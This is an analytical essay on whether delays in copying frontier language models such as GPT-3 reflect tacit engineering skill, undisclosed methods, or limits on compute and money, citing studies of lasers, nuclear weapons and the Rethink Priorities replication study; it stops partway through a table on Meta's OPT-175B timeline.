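# Outside replication of frontier language models as evidence about tacit training know-how

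## Training a large language model, and the kinds of knowledge it takes

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation, one fragment at a time. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such programs. Building one that matches the best takes an enormous quantity of text, thousands of specialised chips and a team of engineers, so a handful of companies usually build the most advanced models first. OpenAI did so with GPT-3, which it announced in May 2020. Other groups then set out to build similar models, and outsiders have tried to match most of the major advances since. These attempts have taken anywhere from months to years.

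Several things can cause such a delay. The followers may lack chips or money, or may see no reason to hurry. The leading company may keep an important method secret. Its engineers may also have learned, over months of practice, a skill that no document contains. Sociologists of science call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill or judgement that people have but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. If tacit knowledge causes much of the delay, a rival gains less than it might expect from a detailed paper or even a stolen copy of the code, and may gain more by hiring one experienced engineer. Judging whether it does requires some idea of what the engineers do.

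### How a model is made

Developers start by gathering web pages, books, computer code and other documents. They throw away much of this text, because raw web text is full of duplicates, menus and spam. Engineers write filters to find the better material and decide how much of each kind of text to keep. Another program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token. It starts as an architecture (the code that fixes its structure) and billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are random at first. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next, and computes the size of the error, or loss. It then calculates which small change to each parameter would have lowered the loss, and makes those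 changes. It repeats this many thousands of times. The learning rate sets how large each change is. A rate that is too low wastes time, while one that is too high may make the loss shoot up and never come back down, which engineers call loss divergence. The learning rate is one of many hyperparameters, the settings that people choose for a run, as opposed to the parameters, which the program finds.

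GPT-3 was too large to fit on any single chip of its day. Its 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and even in 2022 the best training chip on the market had 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also requires storing several more numbers for each parameter. Engineers therefore split the model across a group of chips, run several such groups in parallel on different text, and keep all the chips synchronized, so a slow or faulty chip can delay the rest.

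Chips fail during a run that lasts for weeks, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the parameters and anything else it needs to resume. After a crash or a divergence, engineers restart from an earlier checkpoint, sometimes with a lower learning rate and sometimes skipping the text that seemed to cause the trouble. They lose whatever the chips computed after that checkpoint.

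A pretrained model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training makes it useful. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as steering the model towards outputs that people rate highly. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They then often use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score from human raters or an automatic check. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get much of their ability from this stage. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, is the best-known early example. A developer can also use another company's model to write the training examples, a shortcut called distillation.

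Throughout training, developers test checkpoints on fixed sets of questions to see whether the run is on course. They also use these tests to compare the finished model with its rivals. The scores need careful interpretation, because a question that appeared in the training text measures memory, and a small change in a question's wording can change the result.

### Counting the arithmetic

Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that it uses. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

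training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from counting. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, which adds four. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

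OpenAI reports that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. A chip that sustained 10^14 operations a second would need about a century to do this, and a thousand such chips in parallel would need a little over five weeks. Seger and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million for the computing cost.

The rule holds for models that use all their parameters on every token, as GPT-3 does. It also covers only the successful run, leaving out small trial runs, abandoned attempts and work discarded when a team returns to an earlier checkpoint. Two teams that plan the same run of 3.15 × 10^23 operations can therefore use quite different amounts of compute in total, and part of the difference may be due to skill.

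### Knowledge that does not travel on paper

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, pointed out that a cyclist can keep his balance without being able to say how, even if his idea of how he does it is entirely wrong. Similarly, a textbook's list of symptoms is useless to medical students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. Polanyi also mentioned the physicist and Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice, Harry Gold, and recognised him only on seeing a film of him walking. Polanyi argued that in each case a person relies on many small cues while attending to something else, and that attending to the cues themselves spoils the performance. He allowed that careful study can identify some of them. Motion studies, for example, can pick out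 some of the muscular acts in a skill, but the learner must still learn how to combine them.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied this kind of knowledge in *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed the spread of a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he interviewed their members, and later the North American groups that had supplied them with information. Nobody he interviewed had built the laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The groups that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Help from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device did not work either. Money was hardly the obstacle, since the equipment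 cost between £500 and £2,000 and much of it was standard in any laser laboratory.

Often the experts did not know which details mattered. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which one group found impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

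Collins's evidence is less clear-cut than later summaries suggest, because the scientists he studied also kept secrets. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and meant that this was deliberate policy. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. So the written sources were inadequate, but some of what they lacked could have been written down.

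*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) sorts what a laboratory visit can pass on into five kinds of knowledge. One is "concealed knowledge", the tricks that the expert prefers not to tell or that a journal has no room for. The other four remain even when the expert is willing to explain everything and has unlimited space to do it. The expert may not realise what the learner needs to hear, while the learner does not know what to ask. Some things have to be shown or felt. The expert may do something important that the visitor copies without either of them noticing. And some abilities are like speaking one's native language, which people do without knowing how.

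His example was a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once it starts. A Moscow group had reported very high values for about twenty years, and no Western laboratory could come close to them. Some suspected that the Russians had special crystals. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, still without success. He came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week's work they got a high value, first on a Russian crystal and then on an American one, which showed that the Russians' material was not the whole explanation. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

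Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended the argument to a much larger technology, nuclear weapons, in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They drew on interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories and on the history of the bomb's spread. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen. The Soviet Union then took four years to copy the American design, slightly longer than the original project, even though Fuchs had supplied a detailed diagram and description. The Soviet project's scientific leader said his people had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Britain took five years,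 although it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, and that if no one practised it for a couple of generations, people would more or less have to reinvent the bomb.

Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledged weak points in their evidence. Both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. The same problem arises when a team copies a language model while waiting for chips. Some of the designers also had a motive to stress their own judgement, since they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. And three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than it had. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the work, Mackenzie and Spinardi added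 that their findings did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. This evidence suggests that the need for tacit knowledge slowed competent, well-funded copiers but did not stop them.

### Tacit, undisclosed and codified knowledge in a training run

Applied to language models, these studies call for a distinction between three kinds of knowledge, which a single training run can illustrate.

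Codified knowledge is knowledge that a competent outsider can use directly from a paper, manual or configuration file. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gives a learning rate of 0.00006 for the largest model. Anyone building a similar model can use that number as effectively as OpenAI did.

Undisclosed knowledge is knowledge that an organisation could write down, and often already has, but keeps to itself. It includes what Collins calls concealed knowledge. For example, if a company has code for filtering web text unusually well, an employee could send it to a rival in a minute. Outsiders may need a year to develop something as good, and to an observer that delay would look the same as one caused by a lack of skill.

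Engineers rely on tacit knowledge when, for example, the loss jumps in the third week of a run. The loss may settle on its own, or the run may be ruined. Waiting wastes expensive chip time if the loss keeps climbing, but going back to a checkpoint too soon throws away good work. Someone who has watched many runs may have a sense of which jumps are harmless but be unable to state a rule that a newcomer could follow.

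The last two differ in whether outsiders could get them from the company's files. If the company published every file it has, the filtering recipe would stop being an advantage, but the feel for restarts would stay with the people who have it. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because when a paper leaves out an important setting, readers can't tell whether the company hid it or its engineers never realised that it mattered, as happened with the laser electrodes. Engineers can also turn some of their judgement into codified knowledge by writing down what they did at each jump in the loss, and a programmer can build part of it into software that restarts runs automatically. Collins described the same thing in physics, where a difficult experiment becomes routine once somebody packages it as equipment that anyone can switch on.

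Seger and colleagues, writing about the risks of releasing powerful models, listed the parts of a model that a developer can release, including its architecture, weights and training code. They argued that each further release makes the model easier to reproduce. Good hyperparameters help, and so does the code that cleans and loads the data. Computing power remained a separate barrier, and they judged that in 2023 only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could train a frontier model. In a footnote, they say that graduate-level coursework is enough to fine-tune an existing model, meaning to train it a little further for a particular purpose, but that practice in training models would probably help with problems such as divergence and running out of memory. They did not measure this, and the footnote concerns only fine-tuning, which is a small job. Pretraining leaves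 far more room for such problems, since a run can last for weeks and occupy a thousand chips.

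## What a delay in copying can and cannot show

A replication lag is the time between when a capability first appears and when another group matches it. It is easy to measure from release dates, but it includes everything that happened to the follower in between, not only learning a skill.

### The parts of a lag

Before a lab copies a model, someone there has to recognize that the result matters. The think tank Rethink Priorities studied GPT-3 and eight similar models in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* and concluded that failing to recognize this probably held back DeepMind and Google's other AI teams. They had the engineers, data and chips, but had not seen how useful such a model would be or how predictably models improve as they get larger.

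Next, managers have to agree to pay for an attempt. The team needs chips, money to run them, and data. Data was relatively cheap in GPT-3's day. Rethink Priorities puts the raw text at about $660,000, roughly a thirtieth of what an average project of this kind spent on computing. The team must also rediscover any methods the leader kept secret and acquire whatever tacit skill the job requires. The training run then takes weeks or months. Finally, the follower may delay publishing the finished model. DeepMind finished its Gopher model in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind published nine months later than it could have.

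In an invented example, two groups each match a leading model exactly 20 months after its release, and each takes the steps one at a time.

| Step | Group A (months) | Group B (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the result matters | 8 | 1 |
| Deciding to try | 3 | 1 |
| Getting chips and money | 2 | 1 |
| Getting data | 1 | 2 |
| Rediscovering undisclosed methods | 1 | 3 |
| Acquiring tacit skill | 0 | 8 |
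| The run itself | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting before release | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

Release dates alone cannot show whether a group was slow to copy a result because it started late or because it lacked know-how. Two hypothetical groups could have the same delay for these different reasons. Group A is a rich company that ignored the original result for most of a year, though its engineers already had experience training large models. Group B is a start-up that began almost at once, then lost eight months to training runs that diverged for reasons nobody there could explain. A full set of the leader's files would have saved Group A one month and Group B three. An experienced engineer might have saved Group B most of the eight months but would not have helped Group A finish sooner.

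In real projects, the steps overlap. If a team waits nine months for its chips and spends six of those months practising on small models, the practice adds nothing to the delay, even if the team would have failed without it.

Skill and money can also substitute for each other. Rethink Priorities roughly modeled this tradeoff for 2022. With a total computing budget of about $2 million, a group could replicate GPT-3 only if it had talent and hardware that perhaps three to seven laboratories in the world possessed. With about $10 million, it could afford more failures and a less efficient run, and four people with two years' combined experience would be enough. So when a mediocre team gives up after spending $2 million, both a lack of money and a lack of skill correctly explain the failure.

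Waiting also makes replication cheaper. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a group that starts two years later needs about a sixteenth of the money. It may therefore succeed where an earlier group failed, even if it is no better at training models.

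### The attempts that outsiders never see

Very few groups have tried to copy a particular model. Rethink Priorities found only two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3 in its first two years, OPT-175B by Meta and GPT-NeoX by the volunteer collective EleutherAI. Several other companies built comparable models for their own purposes. If nobody copies a model for a year, the reason may therefore be a lack of ability or just a lack of interest. The groups that do try tend to be the ones that already believed they had the people and the chips, so their lags probably understate how long an ordinary group would need.

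Failures are even harder to count. According to its own account, *EleutherAI* (2022), the collective started in July 2020 to replicate GPT-3, and its early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Its largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Outsiders know how far it got because it released what it made. A company that abandons a training run after repeated divergences has little reason to tell anyone. A lack of skill would be most likely to show in these missing cases, so the published record probably makes tacit knowledge look less important than it is.

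Release dates can make a follower's lag look longer or shorter than it was. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that Anthropic held back the first version of its model Claude for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Judged by release dates, Anthropic would therefore seem half a year further behind than it was. When the leader holds back, its head start is longer than the dates suggest. Rethink Priorities estimates, for example, that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months.

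The measured delay also depends on what counts as a match. The think tank required a replica to have the same architecture as the original and to score within 2% of it on the same benchmarks. This rule is clear but somewhat arbitrary. A tighter margin or a different set of benchmarks could add months to the delay or turn a success into a failure. Matching scores also show only that the follower's model performs about as well on those tests, not whether the follower achieved this through skill, by spending more or by training on the leader's outputs.

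### Four accounts of what holds followers back

People in the industry disagree about which part of the lag matters most, and some of them hold more than one view.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, came close to explaining delays in copying by tacit skill in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Asked how a company that gives its methods away can protect itself, he answered that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, and that DeepSeek's lasting one is a team whose members accumulate know-how as they work. "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost," he said. In theory anyone could copy Nvidia's chips, he said, but building a team from scratch and catching up with the next generation would take a long time. At DeepSeek, a young researcher thought of a more efficient design for attention, the part of a model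 that relates each token to the others, and a team then spent months getting it to work.

If Liang is right, new teams should have trouble with their first large run even with a generous budget, and do better on their second. But according to the interview, nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had come back from working or studying overseas. This counts against the strongest version of Liang's account, in which skill spreads only through contact with people who have it. The team may have learned from other Chinese engineers or from their own mistakes, but either way they acquired the skill without having worked in an American laboratory.

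**Undisclosed methods.** In his 2025 talk, Amodei warned of industrial espionage against American laboratories and spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Such secrets are almost the opposite of tacit knowledge, because a competent thief could use them the same day.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the longer case in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that better methods raise efficiency by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. Two years of secret progress would then be worth ten times as much computing power, and four years a hundred times. He thought many of these secrets could pass to a rival in a short conversation. Employees of trading firms had told him that an hour's talk with a competitor could similarly wipe out their firm's edge. He argued that open models were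 good in 2024 because the laboratories had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier. Since they had stopped, he expected the gaps between laboratories, and between closed and open models, to widen greatly. If he is right, a gap should also close abruptly after a leak, whether or not anyone changes jobs. Both men were arguing for tighter security, which is a reason to treat their estimates of what the secrets are worth with some care.

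Rethink Priorities ranked access to computing power as the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3, followed by expertise. It estimated that an average project spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a range of 3 to 81 times. But salaries are a poor measure of how scarce expertise is, because they leave out the cost of finding people who are good enough. A project can also stall because it lacks one engineer whose salary would be a tiny part of the budget.

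Liang also saw chips as the constraint. In the 2024 interview he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that bans on shipments of advanced chips were. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* reports that two years later, in a leaked talk to investors, he called access to compute the main gap between the United States and China. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which draws on minutes of the same meeting, he described his staff as "regular people" who work well together. Amodei likewise argued that however far costs fall, whoever has more chips can still train the better model. If they are right, followers should catch up roughly in order of their budgets, export controls should lengthen lags, and a rich newcomer should be able to catch up without hiring anyone from the leader.

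The best statistical support comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper covers 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and estimates how far each one's score on a broad knowledge test depended on its training compute, release period and developer. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. But a copier aims at a level that somebody has already reached, and techniques matter more there. The compute that major developers needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold over the period, and individual companies' own techniques contributed about as much to the fall as shared ones.

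Mertens and colleagues also cannot say what a company's advantage consists of. They infer it from scores higher than compute and date would predict, so their estimate does not separate private data and methods from what they call "engineering excellence". They left out reasoning models, and they had to rely on outside estimates of compute for some of the largest closed models.

One view is that leading labs have no lasting barrier against copying. Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, argued this in a memo he circulated inside the company in early April 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The research firm SemiAnalysis published the memo a month later in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, making clear that it disagreed (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). "We have no secret sauce," Sernau wrote. He said hobbyists were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with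 $10 million and 540 billion. He also thought keeping secrets was hopeless, because researchers kept leaving for other companies and took what they knew with them. The business site Quartz revived the argument in January 2025, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. On this view, lags should keep shrinking, and neither secrecy nor money should give a lab more than a short lead.

Sernau's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. Most of his examples started from LLaMA, a model that Meta had pretrained and that leaked in March 2023. The hobbyists only fine-tuned it, which takes much less work than training from scratch. Sernau himself called training from scratch "the hard path". One of his examples, a set of models by Cerebras, was trained that way, but Cerebras is a chip company, not a hobbyist. His comparisons also favoured the followers. He noted that more than half the time, users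 either preferred a small model called Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference. That counts every tie in Koala's favour, and users who had a preference chose ChatGPT slightly more often.

### Observations that would favour tacit skill

If a competent team had a full recipe and enough chips and still failed to copy a model, that would suggest the work depends on tacit skill. But it is hard to know whether a recipe is full. A fully open model comes closest, since its makers release the data, code and training records along with the weights, but they may still have overlooked a setting. If the missing setting was the only problem, adding it to the files should fix the problem for every later team. If new teams still fail with the corrected files, tacit skill becomes the better explanation. Success is easier to interpret, because if newcomers match a model from the files alone, with nobody to ask,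 tacit skill cannot be much of a barrier to that particular job.

Success that follows people rather than documents would also be evidence of tacit know-how, for instance if groups that hire a leader's engineers catch up while equally rich groups with the same papers do not. But an engineer who changes jobs carries secrets as well as skill, as both Sernau and Aschenbrenner pointed out. What happens after the move may show which of the two mattered. A new hire can pass on a secret in an hour, and it still works if they leave the next day. Skill should take much longer to pass on. The Glasgow physicists, for example, needed three separate weeks of work alongside their Russian colleague. A skilled engineer should also be able to help with problems the old employer never had, such as a fault peculiar to a different make of chip.

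The last sign of tacit know-how would be trial and error that written accounts do not reduce. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on computing for GPT-3's final run, well above the minimum of $4.6 million that Seger and colleagues cite, and $49 million on the whole project. For Meta's OPT-175B, it estimates $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million for the whole project. By these estimates, OpenAI spent about $3.10 on experiments and failed attempts for every dollar of the final run, and Meta spent about $2.50, although Meta's team had OpenAI's paper to work from. The similar ratios don't show that the paper helped little, because the total for GPT-3 could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million, and some of the experiments would have been worth doing in any case.

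A fairer test would compare teams with similar hardware before and after someone publishes a detailed account of a training run. If the missing knowledge could be written down, everyone who reads the account should waste less, including teams on their first run. If it was tacit, first-time teams should still waste about as much as their predecessors did, and only teams on their second or third run should improve.

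## How long GPT-3 took to reproduce, 2020 to 2022

Most of what outsiders know about how GPT-3 spread comes from the Rethink Priorities study. Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours on it, mainly between April and August 2022, and consulted about 30 people. About 17 of them had worked on large language models, and the rest had worked on AI governance. Besides his nine case studies, he looked at several other models more briefly.

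Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text, uses all its parameters on every token and took at least 10^23 operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Two of his nine cases, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and PanGu-alpha, which Huawei built with Peking University and other partners, did not meet this definition, but he found them interesting for other reasons.

Many of Cottier's estimates span a factor of ten, and he wrote that many of his main conclusions rest on argument and intuition rather than hard evidence. He warned on the front sheet of his database that the data were incomplete and that the sources were not necessarily the most reliable. He gave most figures a 90% confidence interval, and where he had no systematic way to work one out, he asked himself what range he would bet on.

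### The order in which the followers arrived

By September 2022 Cottier had found 13 models that met his definition, including the original.

| Announced | Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | 204 |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | 178 |
| September 2021 | LaMDA-PT | Google | 137 |
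| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 |
| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | 245 |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | 260 |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | 176 |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University (China) | 130 |

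Cottier thought LaMDA-PT was probably worse than GPT-3, and gave HyperCLOVA, which works mainly in Korean, an even chance of being as capable as GPT-3.

The two best-known figures from the study are that DeepMind took 7 months to beat GPT-3 and Meta took 23 to replicate it. Both periods start with OpenAI's paper, but the first ends when Gopher finished training and the second ends when Meta published OPT-175B. Meta finished training a little over 19 months after OpenAI's paper, and DeepMind published about 18 months after it. DeepMind therefore finished training its model a year before Meta did, but published only five months earlier.

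Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind up to May 2022 came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, working alone or with a university or a state. No university, volunteer group or government laboratory had built one alone. A shortage of money or a shortage of skill would explain this pattern equally well, because the companies that could afford the chips also employed the experienced engineers.

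### What the original and the copy cost

Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 (range $5 million to $33 million) and $1.7 million for OPT-175B (range $1.5 million to $2.3 million). He counted 25 people in OpenAI's core team and 11 in Meta's.

Most of the sevenfold fall in cost came from better chips. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, while Meta used the A100, which has two and a half times the peak speed and, in the version Meta used, more than twice the memory. Meta also used its chips more efficiently than OpenAI had, reaching about 47% of their theoretical speed, against a reported 21% for GPT-3. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), Meta's speed was roughly 17% higher than Nvidia's own researchers had published for similar hardware.

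OpenAI never released the tools it used to split GPT-3 across many chips, but other teams could use free software from Nvidia. Nvidia first published Megatron-LM, a set of training programs, in 2019, and in April 2021 its researchers described how to scale the method to thousands of chips. By then a team could download much of what it would have had to work out for itself in 2020 to spread a model of this size over hundreds of chips. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used the code. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that Megatron-LM and a similar tool from Microsoft were frustrating to use and extend, but that he was glad to have them.

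Cottier estimated that the whole project cost $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. He had no record of either company's spending on experiments, so he assumed, based on one expert's opinion and his own intuition, that a project uses about three times as much computing as its final run, with a range of two to five. Because he applied the same assumption to both projects, OpenAI and Meta appear to have spent similar amounts on experiments for each dollar of the final run, and the totals cannot show which team wasted more.

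### Why computing power came first and expertise second

Cottier ranked ideas below computing power and expertise as an obstacle, since the important ideas were mostly public. Apart from the cost figures, his best evidence for putting computing power first was that two groups trained large models once others provided the computing. The French state gave BigScience, an open collaboration that the start-up Hugging Face had initiated, computing time worth about $3 million, which it used to train BLOOM. Zhipu.AI, a Chinese start-up, paid for the computing behind Tsinghua University's GLM-130B. A lack of skill did not stop either group, although both included people with relevant experience.

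He also thought that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience training models with billions of parameters, including finding faults at that scale. The study includes a small mathematical model of how much money could make up for a lack of experience.

Suppose a group rented A100 chips at Google's list price and carried out GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 operations once, with every chip running at its theoretical maximum. It would pay about $0.82 million. A real project's budget also depends on these quantities:

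- K is the project's total computing divided by that of the final run. It is higher for a team that needs more experiments and more attempts.
- D is the fraction of the list price that the group pays. Long rental contracts lower it, and owning the chips lowers it further.
- U is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the team achieves.

The budget is then:

total computing cost ≈ $0.82 million × K × D ÷ U

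Cottier's illustrative values give these results:

| Team | K | D | U | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the best laboratories, with its own chips | 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | $1.0 million |
| A start-up with four engineers who have at least a year's experience each | 4 | 0.35 | 0.4 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them, renting | 5 | 0.63 | 0.3 | $8.6 million |

In his summary, he rounded the first and last of these up to $2 million and $10 million. The ranges are wide, at $0.5 million to $5 million for the smaller budget and $3 million to $30 million for the larger.

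The cost rises almost ninefold from the top row to the bottom row. Differences in the price of access to chips account for about a factor of two. The remaining factor of about four comes from inexperience, which leads to extra attempts and idle hardware. That extra cost would be trivial for a company the size of Meta or Google but could be prohibitive for a university department.

The fourfold penalty depends on inputs that Cottier chose because they seemed plausible. One industry researcher told him that a team learning from scratch might need ten times as much computing for its experiments as for the final run, which would more than double the beginners' cost. The model also assumes that a team with enough money to keep trying will eventually succeed. Anyone who believes that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier would dispute that assumption, so the model cannot settle whether it is one.

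### What DeepMind and Google were missing

Cottier thought that DeepMind and Google's other teams had the skill and the chips but had not realized that larger models would pay off. Once they did, they built Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM.

DeepMind's speed is good evidence for this. Seven months is very little time to assemble a team, write the software, prepare the data and train a model larger than GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, but that "GPT-3 did add an organizational push".

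Google was slower. Cottier estimated that it took 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with PaLM. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that laboratories like Google's clearly had the resources to make an equivalent even before OpenAI, but that it was unclear whether it would have been a priority. PaLM's technical record supports Turc, because it was the only model Cottier knew of whose developers had used as much as half of their chips' theoretical speed, and a company short of engineering skill would hardly have managed that. But Google had already trained LaMDA-PT by then, so PaLM is weaker evidence of the skill Google had in 2020.

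OpenAI made the insight behind GPT-3 public in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, when it published its research on how performance grows with size. Other laboratories lacked the conviction to spend millions of dollars on it. Public interest in GPT-3 surged only when people began posting examples of what it could do, and Cottier judged that this publicity sped up the followers more than donated computing or free software did. He guessed that GPT-3's example brought DeepMind's and Google's work forward by six months, though he thought anything from one to 18 months was possible.

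"Lack of insight" may be too strong for DeepMind, which was already building larger models. Cottier acknowledged that its researchers may have seen the potential about as clearly as OpenAI's did, and that OpenAI was just more willing to bet on it. DeepMind had also hired Irving from OpenAI before GPT-3 existed, so its progress doesn't show how fast a lab without ties to OpenAI would have caught up.

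### EleutherAI's attempt

EleutherAI was closer to a complete outsider. Its volunteers set out to reproduce GPT-3 in July 2020 and trained progressively larger models. GPT-Neo, released in March 2021, had up to 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, released that June, had 6 billion. They did this early work on chips that Google lent to researchers for free, but the allowance was too small to train a model the size of GPT-3.

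CoreWeave, then a young cloud-computing company, offered more computing power because it wanted someone to test its hardware and show it what training a large language model requires. Black told Cottier that EleutherAI spent none of its own money on computing. The group began writing the GPT-NeoX software in December 2020 and finished training the 20-billion-parameter model on 25 January 2022. Black and Stella Biderman did most of the work, and most contributors worked on it far less than full time.

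Cottier tried to estimate how much OpenAI's publication decisions had helped or hindered the volunteers. They lacked the resources to search for good hyperparameters at that size, so they based theirs on the values in the GPT-3 paper. Cottier estimated the time this saved at one month in his summary and two weeks in a more detailed part of the study. He thought they lost two months because no code for training such a model had been published, and another four weeks because they lacked a large enough dataset and code to prepare one. They built their own dataset, the Pile, parts of which Meta later used for OPT.

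By these estimates, the project spent about three months of its year and a half recreating undisclosed work that OpenAI could have shared as files. Meta, which had more engineers, lost only about two weeks for lack of code, by the same reckoning. Staff and experience seem to have made the missing files less important, which makes it harder to separate the effect of secrecy from that of skill.

The quality of EleutherAI's engineering is a better test of whether outsiders lacked tacit skill. Its chips ran at about 38% of their theoretical speed, and preliminary work used only about a third of the project's total computing, so K was about 1.5. Both figures are better than those Cottier assumed for beginners, and the K value is better than even his figure for the best laboratories. Biderman told him that the case was exceptional, because the team had learned a great deal from GPT-J and similar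 models and had "probably got a bit lucky". If so, part-time volunteers acquired the necessary skill within about 18 months by practising on smaller models. However, their model had only a ninth of GPT-3's parameters, and faults may be harder to handle in a larger one.

EleutherAI never trained a model with 175 billion parameters, and it is disputed whether the group was unable to or chose not to. Cottier classed the project as a failed replication and judged that EleutherAI could not have succeeded before February 2022. The amount of computing that CoreWeave donated supports his judgment. It came to about 10^23 operations, while GPT-3's final training run alone took more than three times as many.

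There were also good reasons not to continue. In March 2022 DeepMind published evidence that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated from DeepMind's formula that a model with only 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, could equal GPT-3's expected loss with about a third of the computing. That was four times as many tokens as were used to train GPT-3, but he thought a group like EleutherAI could now manage it if it could gather enough text. In May 2022 Meta began giving researchers access to a model of GPT-3's size, which removed another reason to build one.

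A smaller model also served some of the group's purposes well. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes releasing partly trained copies, saved every thousand steps, for research on safety and on how models change during training. Both explanations may be right, for different periods. The volunteers lacked the chips until early 2022, and after that they had little reason to copy the original design. Neither explanation involves a failed attempt at 175 billion parameters, so this case doesn't show whether the volunteers had the skill to train a model that large.

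### Where Meta's 23 months went

Meta's OPT-175B is the one deliberate copy of GPT-3 at full size, and enough dates are public to divide up its lag.

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Before the known start of the project | Late May 2020 to early October 2021 | 16 months |
| Preparation and trial runs | Early October to 5 November 2021 | 1 month |
| Final training run | 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 | 2 months |
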